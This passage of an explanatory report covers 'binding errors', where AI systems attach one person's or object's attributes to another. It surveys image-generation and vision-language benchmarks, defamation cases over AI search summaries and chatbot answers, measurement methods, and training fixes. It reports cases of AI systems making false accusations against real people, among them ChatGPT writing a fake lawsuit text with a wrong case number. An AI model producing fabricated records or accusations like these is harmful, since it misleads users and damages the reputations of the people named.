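The best generators handled appearance much better than faces. Nano Banana Pro succeeded for 95.4% of people, GPT-Image-1.5 for 94.5% and Seedream for 91.8%. Qwen-Image-Edit succeeded for only 48.4% and had a swap in 22.9% of images. Poses often failed, mostly through drift. Nano Banana Pro got only 68.0% of them right, but it confused 1.2% with another person's pose. The three best generators had almost no drift in expressions, but they blended expressions in 9% to 14% of images, for example by spreading one person's smile to someone else.

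### Later tests

No one seems to have published a rerun of MultiBind on newer generators. *MIBE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used human judges in July 2026, but mostly on generators of the same generation as those MultiBind tested. Its scenes contained two, four, six or eight people and objects. Two annotators checked whether everyone and everything was there, looked right and did what the prompt described. GPT-Image-1.5 did best, but both annotators accepted all three points in only 28.1% of its images. The figure rose to 61.2% when one annotator's approval was enough for each point.

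These figures include missing people and wrong actions, so they aren't rates of binding errors. But the errors can be linked. When a generator left someone out, it sometimes put that person's suit, tie or facial features on another person in the scene. A measure that only checks whether the suit appears somewhere in the image would count this as a success.

For newer generators, only overall scores are available. In *MDMR-Bench* (October 2026), an AI judge gave GPT-Image-2 a score of 88.8 out of 100 for combining several reference pictures, compared with 77.5 for GPT-Image-1.5. Nano Banana Pro got 85.1, and the best open generator, FLUX.2, got 51.3. *LongBanana* (November 2026) gave Nano Banana 2 a score of 78.4 on long tasks with several references, ahead of the older Seedream 4 (63.6) and GPT Image 1 (61.8). OpenAI's progress between versions suggests that binding has improved, but an overall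 score can rise for other reasons. *MDMR-Bench* still reports lower scores for consistency than for following the prompt, and notes that strong models may copy the wrong details from a reference.

Even a low error rate would affect many pictures. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products. If only 1% of those showed several people, and 10% of those had a blended face, 4 million images a week would have the error.

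## How true facts about one person become false accusations against another

Some binding errors attribute one real person's crimes to another. In 2023, Microsoft's search engine Bing showed a short biography of Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace professor and Air Force veteran. It described his business, teaching post and degrees correctly, then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The prison term belonged to a different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban shortly after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The biography linked to a Wikipedia page about Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled differently from the professor's.

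Libel is a false written statement that harms someone's reputation. In *Libel by Chatbot?*, Browning (2026) uses the term "libel by juxtaposition" for cases where an AI system combines accurate information about two people or companies so that it seems to be about one of them. Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, distinguishes this from libel by hallucination, where a statement is simply untrue. He also lists libel by misquote, which includes crediting a quotation to the wrong person, and libel by omission, where a missing fact changes the meaning of the rest.

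Journalists made this kind of mistake long before AI did. Browning describes an Arkansas newspaper that reported that a lawyer named Eugene Fitzhugh had been indicted, but printed a photograph of another lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh. In 1997, the state's supreme court upheld a verdict for J. Michael Fitzhugh.

Jeffery Battle's case hasn't produced a comparable ruling. He says he reported the mistake to Microsoft many times, and that the false results disappeared and then came back in other places. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh said in an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models* (2023) that he had run the same search and got the same merged biography. Battle sued in July 2023, representing himself, and asked for $25 million. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration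 because Battle had accepted Microsoft's terms of service as an account holder. The court paused the lawsuit without considering whether the biography was defamatory.

### Mix-ups without a shared name

James "Jimmy" Keene, an author, pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to work for the FBI as a prison informant against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. A court eventually convicted Hall. Keene's memoir about this work became the television series *Black Bird*.

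According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, made at least four false statements about him in May and June 2025. Three described him as serving a life sentence without parole, one of them for murdering three women and another in Butner, North Carolina. The fourth was that he "was convicted of drug trafficking". All four summaries cited a Wikipedia page that didn't contain the statements.

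The life sentence probably came from Hall's part of the story. This is an inference rather than a court finding, and it may not explain every detail. For instance, if Hall wasn't convicted of three murders, the model must have got that number elsewhere or made it up.

On 14 September 2026, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let Keene proceed with claims over the three statements about a life sentence, but not the one about drug trafficking. When deciding whether to dismiss a case at this early stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's account of the facts is true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Google displayed or why.

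Keene filed an amended complaint a month later. It adds statements that he dates to between June and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). One repeated the claim that he was serving life in Butner. Others called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", though he says he never sold guns. These drug-dealing descriptions look more like exaggerations of Keene's own past than facts about Hall, so not every error in the lawsuit is a binding error. Google had not responded to the new complaint in court by 15 October.

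ChatGPT also put Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, in the wrong role in a real story, saying he had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower who alerted the authorities to a bribery scandal at Securency, a banknote printing business. Browning classifies this as a hallucination, but the bribery was real and other people were responsible for it, so ChatGPT seems to have switched Hood's role from whistleblower to offender. If nobody involved received a prison sentence, ChatGPT may have invented that part.

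Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023, the first step towards a defamation case in Australia, but he never sued. He said a newer version of ChatGPT correctly described him as the whistleblower. He also mentioned the legal costs and the difficulty of proving how many people had seen the false version.

Browning puts the case of Wolf River Electric, a solar company, in the same category. The company says that a Google AI Overview named it as a defendant in a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general. The lawsuit is real, but it is against other solar companies. If Wolf River's account is right, this is also a binding error, because the AI Overview attributed its competitors' legal problem to Wolf River. The UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) notes that Wolf River can point to a measurable loss, because customers cancelled contracts.

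Sometimes an AI model changes the source of an accusation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud over a sale of crypto assets. A court found that he had failed to register the sale, but it made no finding of fraud, and he settled without admitting any. He has sued Google and X over AI answers that said a federal court had held him responsible for fraud. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh treats this as an overstatement of what is in the documents. It could also be a misattribution, since the SEC alleged fraud and the answers attributed that claim to the court as well.

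### Accusations with no real owner

In other cases, the accusation seems to have no source. In May 2023, Fred Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money as its treasurer. When Riehl asked for the text of the lawsuit, ChatGPT wrote a fake one with a wrong case number.

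The lawsuit was real, but it didn't mention Walters and had nothing to do with embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI. In his complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *First (?) Libel-by-AI (ChatGPT) Lawsuit Filed* (2023), he said every factual statement about him in the summary was false. The foundation presumably has a treasurer, so that job may belong to someone else, but the accusation isn't known to be true of anyone. OpenAI won the case in May 2025.

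Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements its AI made from August to October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and participation in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He says the AI invented all of them, along with the sources it cited. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case and noted that Google doesn't claim the statements are true. The judge made no finding about where the statements came from.

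The accusation would count as a binding error only if there were some sign that the model took the claim from facts about a particular person, as there is with the second Jeffrey Battle. It isn't enough that the accusation is true of somebody, as it is here because many people took part in the riot. By that standard, every false accusation of a common crime would be a binding error.

### Are mix-ups more convincing than inventions?

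There is a plausible argument that binding errors mislead people more easily than inventions do:

1. Each part of a merged account is true of someone.
2. A reader who looks up one part will therefore find a real source that seems to confirm it.
3. Few readers go on to check whether all the parts are about the same person.
4. An invented accusation has no real source, so looking it up tends to expose it.

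It would follow that a merged account fools more readers than an invented one.

The first premise is true of a pure conflation, like Bing's biography of Battle. Other false accounts often mix true details with invented ones, and the true details can make the inventions credible too. The summary about Walters included a real lawsuit, organisation and gun rights advocate, which Browning thinks made it at least superficially credible.

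The best evidence for the second premise comes from software rather than people. Chiang and Lee found that a checker that looks up each claim separately can give a merged biography a perfect score. A human reader's findings depend on the case. In one case from the table, ChatGPT falsely claimed in 2023 that Jonathan Turley, a law professor, had harassed students, and it cited an article in *The Washington Post* as its source.

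| False accusation | What a reader would find by checking |
|---|---|
| Jeffery Battle went to prison for seditious conspiracy | A real conviction of a man with nearly the same name |
| Wolf River Electric is a defendant in Minnesota's lawsuit | A real lawsuit against other solar companies |
| Jimmy Keene is serving a life sentence | A linked Wikipedia page that doesn't support the claim |
| Mark Walters faces a lawsuit for embezzlement | A real lawsuit that doesn't mention him |
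| Jonathan Turley harassed students, according to *The Washington Post* | No such article |

A quick check seems to confirm the whole accusation only in Battle's case, because the name on the conviction looks right. In Wolf River's case, a reader would be reassured to find that the lawsuit exists, but a list of the defendants would show the mistake. So the premise is strongest for people who share a name, though it may also hold for people in the same story. A search for "Brian Hood" and "bribery" will find many pages with both, and a reader has to read one to learn whether he took part in the bribery or reported it.

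The last premise is only partly right, because failing to find a source doesn't prove that an accusation is false. Someone who can't find the article about Turley may conclude that the newspaper removed it. Still, the missing article gives them a reason to doubt the accusation that a reader of Battle's biography wouldn't have.

There is much less evidence about what readers do. Durkin wrote that "many ordinary users would not conduct that further research" unless they had a reason to doubt an AI Overview. Google argued that users could easily check the linked page or the other search results. Both are opinions that aren't based on observing readers. Browning cites a Rutgers University survey in which 48% of Americans trusted AI-generated news "some" or "a lot", compared with 62% for news by journalists. But people who distrust an answer don't necessarily check it.

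The few individual readers in these cases don't settle the matter either. Riehl contacted the foundation and learned that the accusation against Walters was false, but he was a journalist who already knew about the lawsuit. Starbuck says one woman asked him whether the assault allegations were true, and another person seemed to believe he had joined the riot. He describes both claims as inventions, so people can evidently take those seriously too.

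The argument also depends on some readers checking part of an accusation without checking whether the whole account is about one person. Suppose that, of 100 people who read a false accusation, 80 check nothing, 15 look up one part of it, and 5 check whether the whole account is about one person. A merged account fools the first two groups, or 95 people. An invention fools only the 80 who check nothing, if looking up one part is enough to expose it. If nobody checked anything, both kinds of error would fool everyone, so evidence that people rarely check would weaken the argument.

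A merged account can also seem less believable at first than an invented one, because facts from someone else's life may clash with the rest of the biography. For example, an honourably discharged veteran who teaches aviation is unlikely to have waged war on the United States. A model that invents an accusation can fit it to the person, as ChatGPT did when it accused a professor of harassing students. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to show readers both kinds of account, let them search, and count how many believed each one. For now, the argument is plausible for namesakes and weaker for everyone else.

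### Publication, fault and disclaimers

In the US, a federal law called Section 230 generally protects online companies from liability for information that somebody else provides. If Google links to a page that falsely accuses someone, that person can't successfully sue Google for the link. Volokh argued in 2023 that the law doesn't protect Microsoft in Battle's case, because both of Bing's sources were accurate. Bing itself connected them with the word "However" and the surname "Battle" alone, and Battle is suing over that connection.

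A plaintiff must also prove *publication*, meaning that the statement reached someone other than the person it was about. A private answer to one user can be enough. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* points out that defamation law has always applied to personal letters.

Proving that anyone saw a particular answer can be hard, because an AI system may give each user a different one. Keene says that relatives, friends and acquaintances saw two of the statements about him. Starbuck relies partly on Google's AI, which he says produced a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system that he accuses of constantly getting things wrong. Adams accepted the figure for now, because under Delaware's rules a claim only has to be possible at this stage, but it isn't a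 reliable estimate of how many people saw the accusations.

The required degree of *fault* depends on who is suing. A private person may only have to show that the company was negligent, at least if there was a specific loss. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the company knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Volokh thinks Battle is probably a private figure. Keene and Starbuck both have to prove actual malice.

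A company is unlikely to know that its system gave a particular false answer unless somebody reports it. Volokh tentatively argues in *Large Libel Models?* that a company might meet the test for actual malice if it learns of a specific false statement and refuses to act, which is why complaints to the company matter so much in these lawsuits. Keene says he complained three times and that Google apologised each time. Starbuck says he alerted Google on social media and later wrote to its legal department twice before the 22 statements appeared. Adams didn't know what Starbuck's letters said, but thought they might have identified the same accusations.

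Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, and the Georgia court found no actual malice. The court also rejected his argument that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it could make mistakes. It said that by that reasoning no company could operate a language model, however careful it was. Walters had also admitted that the false summary did him no harm.

The Georgia court gave a lot of weight to disclaimers. Riehl had seen several warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong about people and facts. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't provide what he asked for, and it had given him fictional answers before. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position couldn't have taken the output as fact.

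Google made a similar argument in Keene's case, but Durkin thought the situations were too different because someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into a search engine is looking for facts rather than asking a chatbot to write something. He added that a citation makes a summary appear to report what the source contains, so it can discourage people from checking. Neither he nor Adams decided whether a disclaimer could defeat the claims, because it isn't yet clear which warnings users saw.

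Volokh compares a warning that an answer may contain errors to the phrase "rumor has it". Everyone knows rumours can be false, but someone who spreads a false rumour about a crime can still be liable. On this view, the warning isn't enough, because readers will still think the answer may be true.

### The Munich ruling

A German court has gone further than any of the American ones. In 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled on AI Overviews that linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that the court found the AI had confused the publishers with other companies that really were dubious. None of the linked pages contained the connection. The mix-up is a binding error, and it is now a court's finding rather than just an allegation.

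Earlier German rulings had treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for what they displayed, because they merely helped people find it. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes the Munich court as calling the AI Overviews "independent, new, and substantive statements". The court therefore held Google directly responsible for them. It also noted that Google could at least have compared the summaries with the pages they came from.

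Google replied that most users know AI-generated information can be unreliable and can follow the links to check it. The court rejected this defence because the summaries made sense on their own and contained no indication that they might be wrong. It also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. This is a particular problem with binding errors, because if every source page is accurate, the victim has no claim against the people who wrote them, and the only possible defendant is the company that combined the pages.

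The court issued a temporary injunction that bars Google from repeating the claims, and ordered it to pay 80% of the legal costs. It ruled in preliminary proceedings, with sworn statements from the publishers as evidence. Google said it would appeal. A spokesperson told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way AI Overviews work in general. In another statement, which Security Management quotes, Google called the decision "not yet final" and said the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate.

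By late October 2026, two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech, according to Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026). It is unclear whether the second case involved a binding error, and the ruling alone isn't evidence of one, because a court could apply the same principle to an invented claim.

### Why lawsuits don't give an error rate

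Volokh had counted nine lawsuits over AI-generated libel in US courts by June 2026. We can infer almost nothing from that count about how often AI systems make false accusations, because victims can't sue over an accusation they don't know about, and it may have appeared only on a stranger's screen. An employer who reads that an applicant has a criminal record may hire someone else without the applicant ever learning why.

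Most people who do find out probably won't sue. Hood had lawyers and a well-documented story but decided against it. Others may get a correction or lack the money for a case. Those who go to court may also be unusual. Keene, Walters and Starbuck all have some public profile, so people search for their names more often and models have more text about them to get wrong.

The lawsuits can't show what share of false accusations are binding errors either. Plaintiffs have to show that a statement is false and about them, but they don't have to find out whose crime it was. Lawyers also classify these errors differently. Browning puts Hood and Wolf River under hallucination, although each accusation seems to be true of someone else, so counting his examples of libel by juxtaposition would miss both. Some accusations that look invented may come from facts about an obscure namesake whom nobody has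 looked for.

Google says the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate, which could be true even if the rest contain many false accusations. Nine lawsuits could result from a handful of such errors or from millions. To estimate how often they occur, someone has to ask a known number of questions about people and check every answer, including those nobody complained about.

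## How to measure binding errors

To tell whether a wrong answer is a binding error, the checker has to know whose attribute the model gave. This requires a question involving at least two comparable entities, the correct attribute of each, and a record of the model's answer. Xu and colleagues had all three, so they could separate binding errors from other wrong answers about photographs.

The entities also need different attributes. If the leftmost car and its neighbour are both white, a model that confuses them will still answer "white", so its answer won't reveal the error.

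Accuracy and general hallucination rates, unlike Chodavarapu's classification, don't separate binding errors from inventions. D-FActScore shows that a claim is false of the person described, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true of someone else with the same name.

### Tests that change only the pairing

An older approach gives the model two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 sets, each with two such captions and two photographs. A model that only detects which words occur can't distinguish the captions in a set.

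The model scores how well each caption fits each picture, which gives four scores per set. It passes the *text* test if each picture's own caption scores higher than the other caption, and the *image* test if each caption's own picture scores higher than the other picture. To pass the *group* test, it must pass both. A model that scores at random passes the text test one time in four and the group test one time in six, because the two correct pairings have to get the two highest scores. None of the models from 2022 did much better than chance.

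*Winoground* tests more than binding, since some captions depend on idioms or wordplay, such as "it starts with Z and ends with A" for a zebra. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) also describes Winoground's 400 sets as too few to measure specific abilities, and introduces a much larger test called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. In ARO, the model sees one picture at a time and has to pick the right caption.

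### Passing without looking at the picture

Computer programs wrote ARO's wrong captions by rearranging the right ones, which produced sentences like "The grass is eating the horse" that a reader can reject without seeing the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two programs that were given only the captions, one rating plausibility and the other grammar. On nine of ten tasks from ARO and similar tests, these programs beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, which were also given the pictures.

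Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement. They had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions and removed any that fit the picture. They also balanced the questions so that the plausibility and grammar programs scored the wrong caption higher as often as the right one.

This stopped those two programs but not others. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025), Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues trained a model to write captions, and it got 82.4% right on *SugarCrepe* without the pictures. The table compares text-only models with CLIP, using results for ARO from *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023).

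| Test | Text-only model | CLIP with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 83.7% | 63.2% |
| ARO, relations | 86.2% | 59.1% |
| ARO, word order (COCO captions) | 98.7% | 47.3% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | 78.4% | 64.0% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped objects | 74.4% | 61.4% |
| SugarCrepe, all questions | 82.4% | 72.9% |

Only 912 of the 7,512 wrong captions in *SugarCrepe* swap parts of the correct caption. The rest replace or add a word, so a model that picks one has usually accepted something that isn't in the picture, which is not a binding error.

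Udandarao and colleagues recommend going back to two pictures and two captions. A model that ignores the pictures will prefer the same caption both times, so it must get one of the pictures wrong. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) describes the same principle as an image-replacement control, which tests whether the model's preference changes when the picture changes but the captions stay the same.

### What a failed group test means

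The group test avoids that problem, but a model can fail it even after picking the right caption for both pictures, as in this invented example.

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Picture 2 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Picture 2 scores higher than picture 1 with both captions, perhaps because it shows the objects more clearly. The model therefore matches caption 1 to the wrong picture and fails the image test, even though it may not have confused which property belongs to which object.

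Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, measured how often models fail at comparing pictures rather than at choosing captions. They removed the part of each picture's vector that points towards the average of the two captions. They proved that this never changes which caption scores higher for a picture, and that it makes the group score equal the text score. The group score of one version of CLIP on *Winoground* rose from 9% to 31%, so 22 points of its failures came from comparing pictures. But 31% is still close to the 25% expected from random scores.

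Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, instead changed the rule so that a model passes if the two correct scores add up to more than the two wrong ones. The example above passes, since 0.30 + 0.35 is more than 0.28 + 0.33. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 69.75% on *Winoground* under the old rule and 91.38% under the new one. They present the 91.38% score as the first result above the human estimate of 85.5%.

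That comparison is unfair to the humans, because their 85.5% was scored under the old rule and they saw one picture and one caption at a time. The new rule also raises the score for random guessing from 17% to 50%. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score, GPT-4.1 rises from 64 to 83, a smaller gain than in the raw scores.

### Where newer models stand

A model may also find the right answer from differences between the pictures that are unrelated to the captions, because about 97% of the pixels differ between the two pictures in *Winoground* and similar tests. For *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) used an image generator to make 1,776 edits to 80 scenes. Each edit changed one detail, which altered 8% of the pixels on average.

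Some edits give one object a new colour, and others swap the colours of two objects. Only a swap tests binding, because the original and edited pictures contain the same colours. Delisle and Perona tested 22 *dual encoders*, models such as CLIP that turn a picture and a caption into one vector each and compare the vectors. On the group test, these models scored 17% to 52% when one object got a new colour. When two objects swapped colours, 21 models scored 5.8% or less, and the other scored 18.6%.

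The encoders' near-zero scores are good evidence that the pairing has little influence on which caption they prefer. Delisle and Perona conclude that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong pairing, since random scores would pass 16.7% of the time. The scores are not good evidence for that, because a model that can't detect the exchange at all would prefer the same caption for both pictures and also score near zero.

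Chatbots can answer questions about pictures, so Delisle and Perona tested three of them separately by asking them to choose between two captions or two pictures. On 200 edits of all kinds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the group test 42.5% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%. Gemini chose the right picture 76.5% of the time when that picture came first and 30.0% when it came second, so the researchers asked every question in both orders.

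These figures are weak evidence about binding in today's best models. The three chatbots are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and only about a fifth of the edits in the full test are exchanges. The rest change things like the number of objects or what an object is made of.

### How many errors guessing would produce

A test that records which entity's attribute the model gave must still account for guessing. Suppose a picture shows a red, a white, a blue and a black car, and the question is about the red one. One model guesses at random from ten colours, while another identifies the four colours in the picture and guesses among those.

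| Answer | Guesses from ten colours | Guesses from the four visible colours |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 25% |
| Another car's colour | 30% | 75% |
| A colour that no car has | 60% | 0% |
| Share of errors that match another car | 33% | 100% |

A third of the errors from the model that guesses from the whole list of colours look like binding errors, as do all of the other model's errors, even though neither model has linked the red car to another car's colour. In general, with *n* cars of different colours and *v* colours to choose from, (n − 1)/(v − 1) of the errors from a model that guesses from the whole list will look like binding errors.

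If we assume that kind of guessing, we can correct for it. Say a model answers 100 questions about such pictures. It gets 70 right, names another car's colour 20 times and names a colour that no car has 10 times. A model guessing from ten colours would name another car's colour half as often as an absent one, so about 5 of the 20 answers that named another car's colour were probably guesses, and the other 15 were probably binding errors.

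Studies of illusory conjunctions in people, such as *The eye that binds*, subtract one kind of error from the other, which would leave 10 here. The subtraction is correct only if a guess is equally likely to produce either kind of error.

This subtraction doesn't work for the model that guesses among visible colours, because it never names an absent one. All 20 errors could be guesses, so distinguishing guessing from confusion requires further observations.

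One way to measure binding errors is to ask the model about every object. If it calls the red car blue, its answer for the blue car helps show whether it swapped the two colours. With four colours visible, a model that guesses each answer separately will call the blue car red a quarter of the time, or a third of the time if it never uses a colour twice. A much higher rate would indicate real exchanges. Tabi, Husain and Manohar (2026), in *Evidence from multifeature whole-report in visual short-term memory*, used this method with people who had to remember three coloured dots. When the screen showed either the colours or the positions as a cue, people seemed to swap dots in about 15% of trials. When they had to reproduce everything, the figure was about 3%, and only 43% to 63% of those cases were two-way exchanges. Tabi and colleagues warn against comparing the 15% and the 3% directly, because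 with a cue, someone who has forgotten a position can appear to have swapped two dots.

**One method is to ask for two attributes of the same object.** Suppose a model is told about four cars and gets both the colour and the make of the red car wrong, and both answers match other cars. If it guessed them separately, they would match the same car a third of the time. If they nearly always do, it is probably describing the wrong car. In *Role of time in binding features in visual working memory*, Schneegans, McMaster and Bays (2022) showed people three coloured shapes in succession, then showed one of the shapes again and asked for its colour and when it had appeared. People who got the time wrong also tended to report the colour shown at that wrong time, so their memory apparently linked shape and colour through the order of appearance. Matching errors are evidence of confusion, but their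 absence doesn't rule it out, because the model may have taken only the colour from another car.

Changing the colour of the other object is probably the most direct check for a binding error, and image editors now make it fairly easy. If the model calls a red car blue because the image also contains a blue car, repainting the blue car green should change the answer to "green". A model guessing among the visible colours would say "green" only a quarter of the time.

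Confidence can help distinguish binding errors from guesses. In *The eye that binds*, people saw two letters and made more binding errors about the left one, although they were more accurate and confident about it overall. Guessing doesn't easily explain this. With an open model, researchers can read the probability the model gave its answer. A high probability makes a guess unlikely, though the model may still have misread the colour.

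Even then, the estimated rate depends on the assumptions of the statistical model used. *There Is no Theory-Free Measure of "Swaps" in Visual Working Memory Experiments* (Williams, Robinson and Brady, 2022) fitted two standard models to the same simulated answers on a colour wheel. Both fitted the data well, but one estimated that 20% of the answers were swaps and the other 9%. The models differed in whether they treated answers far from any remembered colour as guesses or as imprecise memories.

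### Measuring the information instead

The probes of Huang and colleagues measure what a model's activations reveal, so they don't depend on its answers. The formula for binding information is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

*O* is the list of combinations present and *Z* is the activations. H(O) is the uncertainty about the list, in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known.

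Suppose a picture contains either a red square and a blue circle or a red circle and a blue square, with equal chances. The uncertainty about which scene it shows, H(O), is 1 bit. Activations that record only the colours and shapes leave the full bit of uncertainty, so they contain no binding information. If other activations let a probe identify the scene with 90% certainty, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so those activations contain 0.53 bits of binding information.

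In larger scenes, knowing the colours and shapes already rules out some combinations. To count only what the activations add, Huang and colleagues subtract the information about *F*, the list of features present:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

For pictures of 18 objects, the best probe on DINOv2-Large's patch tokens reduced the uncertainty from 39.9 bits to 3.1 before the subtraction. That is a recovery of 92.2%, close to the 94.1% after the subtraction. On the summary token, the best probe recovered 48.5% before the subtraction and 42.4% after it, while a linear probe recovered only 14.3% before it. These are minimum estimates, because a better probe might recover more.

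The measure also gives lower scores when binding should be harder. In computer-generated scenes, the share recovered after the subtraction rose from 45.0% to 58.7% as the researchers raised the camera, so that fewer objects hid each other. A version of CLIP that accepts larger images kept more binding information than the standard version (56.4% against 47.7% on coloured shapes).

As with other probes, a high figure doesn't guarantee correct answers. Dual encoders, for example, may have no step that extracts the combinations. They compare a picture with a caption by multiplying the corresponding numbers in their vectors and adding up the results, which is a linear operation on the picture's vector for any given caption. If their vectors resemble DINOv2's summary token, where a linear probe found almost no information beyond the features, the comparison can't use most of the binding information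 they contain. A low figure is more conclusive, provided the probe is good enough, because later steps can't restore information that an earlier step has lost.

The method also cannot be used on most commercial assistants, because it needs access to the activations, or on open-ended text such as biographies, because it needs a complete list of possible features.

### Auditing an assistant in use

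An audit of a deployed assistant would have to work from its answers. It should start with a random sample of real conversations, because questions chosen for being difficult would exaggerate the rate. For each statement about a particular person or thing, the auditors would record:

- whom or what the user meant, and whom or what a reader would think the statement describes
- which comparable entities appeared in the conversation or in the pages the assistant opened, and any known namesakes
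- whom the attribute really belongs to, or that a search found nobody
- whether the assistant's source gives the right owner
- what the assistant says when asked again, and when asked about the other entity
- the date, the model version and whether the assistant searched the web

The rate of binding errors depends on which answers it is calculated over. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers involve entities that the assistant could confuse, and 8 of those 400 contain a binding error. The rate is 0.8% of all answers but 2% of those where the error was possible. Both rates are correct, but reporting only one can easily mislead.

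Automatic checking would save work but create false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 statements contain binding errors. A checker that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other statements will flag 575 statements, but only 80 of those contain binding errors. People would need to review the flagged statements, plus a sample of the rest to estimate how many errors the checker missed.

No published audit seems to record all of this. The EBU and BBC study of news assistants came fairly close, but it didn't separately count statements attributed to the wrong speaker, and it used mostly its own questions.

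Existing tests can't show how often binding errors occur in ordinary use, because each one selects situations where they are likely. InstaBind-Lite uses only photographs with several similar objects, and MultiBind uses only scenes with several people. Estimating an ordinary rate from their results would require knowing how often users ask about or request images like these, and the companies hold those records. Binding errors in answers from memory are even harder to count, because a detail that seems invented may be true of somebody obscure. Even a good audit would therefore give a range. The lower end would include only errors traced to another entity, and the upper end would add the untraceable ones.

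## What reduces binding errors, and at what cost

Developers and users can try to reduce binding errors by changing the model, by changing the text it reads or writes, or by checking an answer or action before it does harm. Steering activations, pointing to objects, cropping pictures, listing objects first and SynGen's changes to attention maps each helped with particular models or tasks. Chodavarapu tested one kind of training to avoid the errors and found that its benefits were narrow, although training might seem like a more general solution.

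### Training on near misses

Chodavarapu trained three vision-language models on 1,996 multiple-choice questions about pictures. Each question had a right answer and two wrong ones, one of them a near miss. For a question about the colour of a handle, for example, the near miss was normally the colour of another object in the picture. The training rewarded a model for giving the right answer and for rating it above the wrong ones.

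The table shows accuracy before and after training on CV-Bench, a test by other researchers that uses different pictures.

| Model | Spatial relations, before | Spatial relations, after | Counting, before | Counting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 63.1% | 64.2% |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 61.5% | 59.0% |

All three models got better at judging where one object is relative to another, and LLaVA-NeXT improved a lot. But neither LLaVA model improved on questions about the colour of a particular object, which are the closest to this report's subject. LLaVA-1.5 went from 73.3% to 72.4%, and LLaVA-NeXT stayed at 79.0%. The test had only 105 of these questions, so a gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

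The controls make the spatial result fairly convincing. A model can seem to improve just by changing which answer position it picks more often, so Chodavarapu asked each spatial question with the options in both orders. With the original order alone, LLaVA-1.5's gain would have looked twice as large. Models trained only on other types of question gained at most 3.3 points on spatial relations. Training LLaVA-NeXT only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right" also raised its accuracy on questions about "above" and "below" from 65.4% to 78.8%, so it learned more than a few particular words.

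Another control replaced the pictures with a plain gray image. On Chodavarapu's own questions, LLaVA-1.5 improved more without the picture (39.2% to 44.6%) than with it (48.5% to 51.1%), so it seems to have learned mainly to guess from the wording. The near misses may not have mattered either, since LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% when trained on the right answers alone, about the same as with the full method.

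Training had side effects too. Chodavarapu asked LLaVA-1.5 whether various objects were in a picture, and the right answer was yes half of the time. On the hardest set of these questions, training raised the share of yes answers from 43% to 62%. A first version of the training cut LLaVA-NeXT's counting accuracy from 63.1% to 12.6%, because a bug made it score mostly placeholder tokens for the image instead of the answer.

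### Text that names its subject

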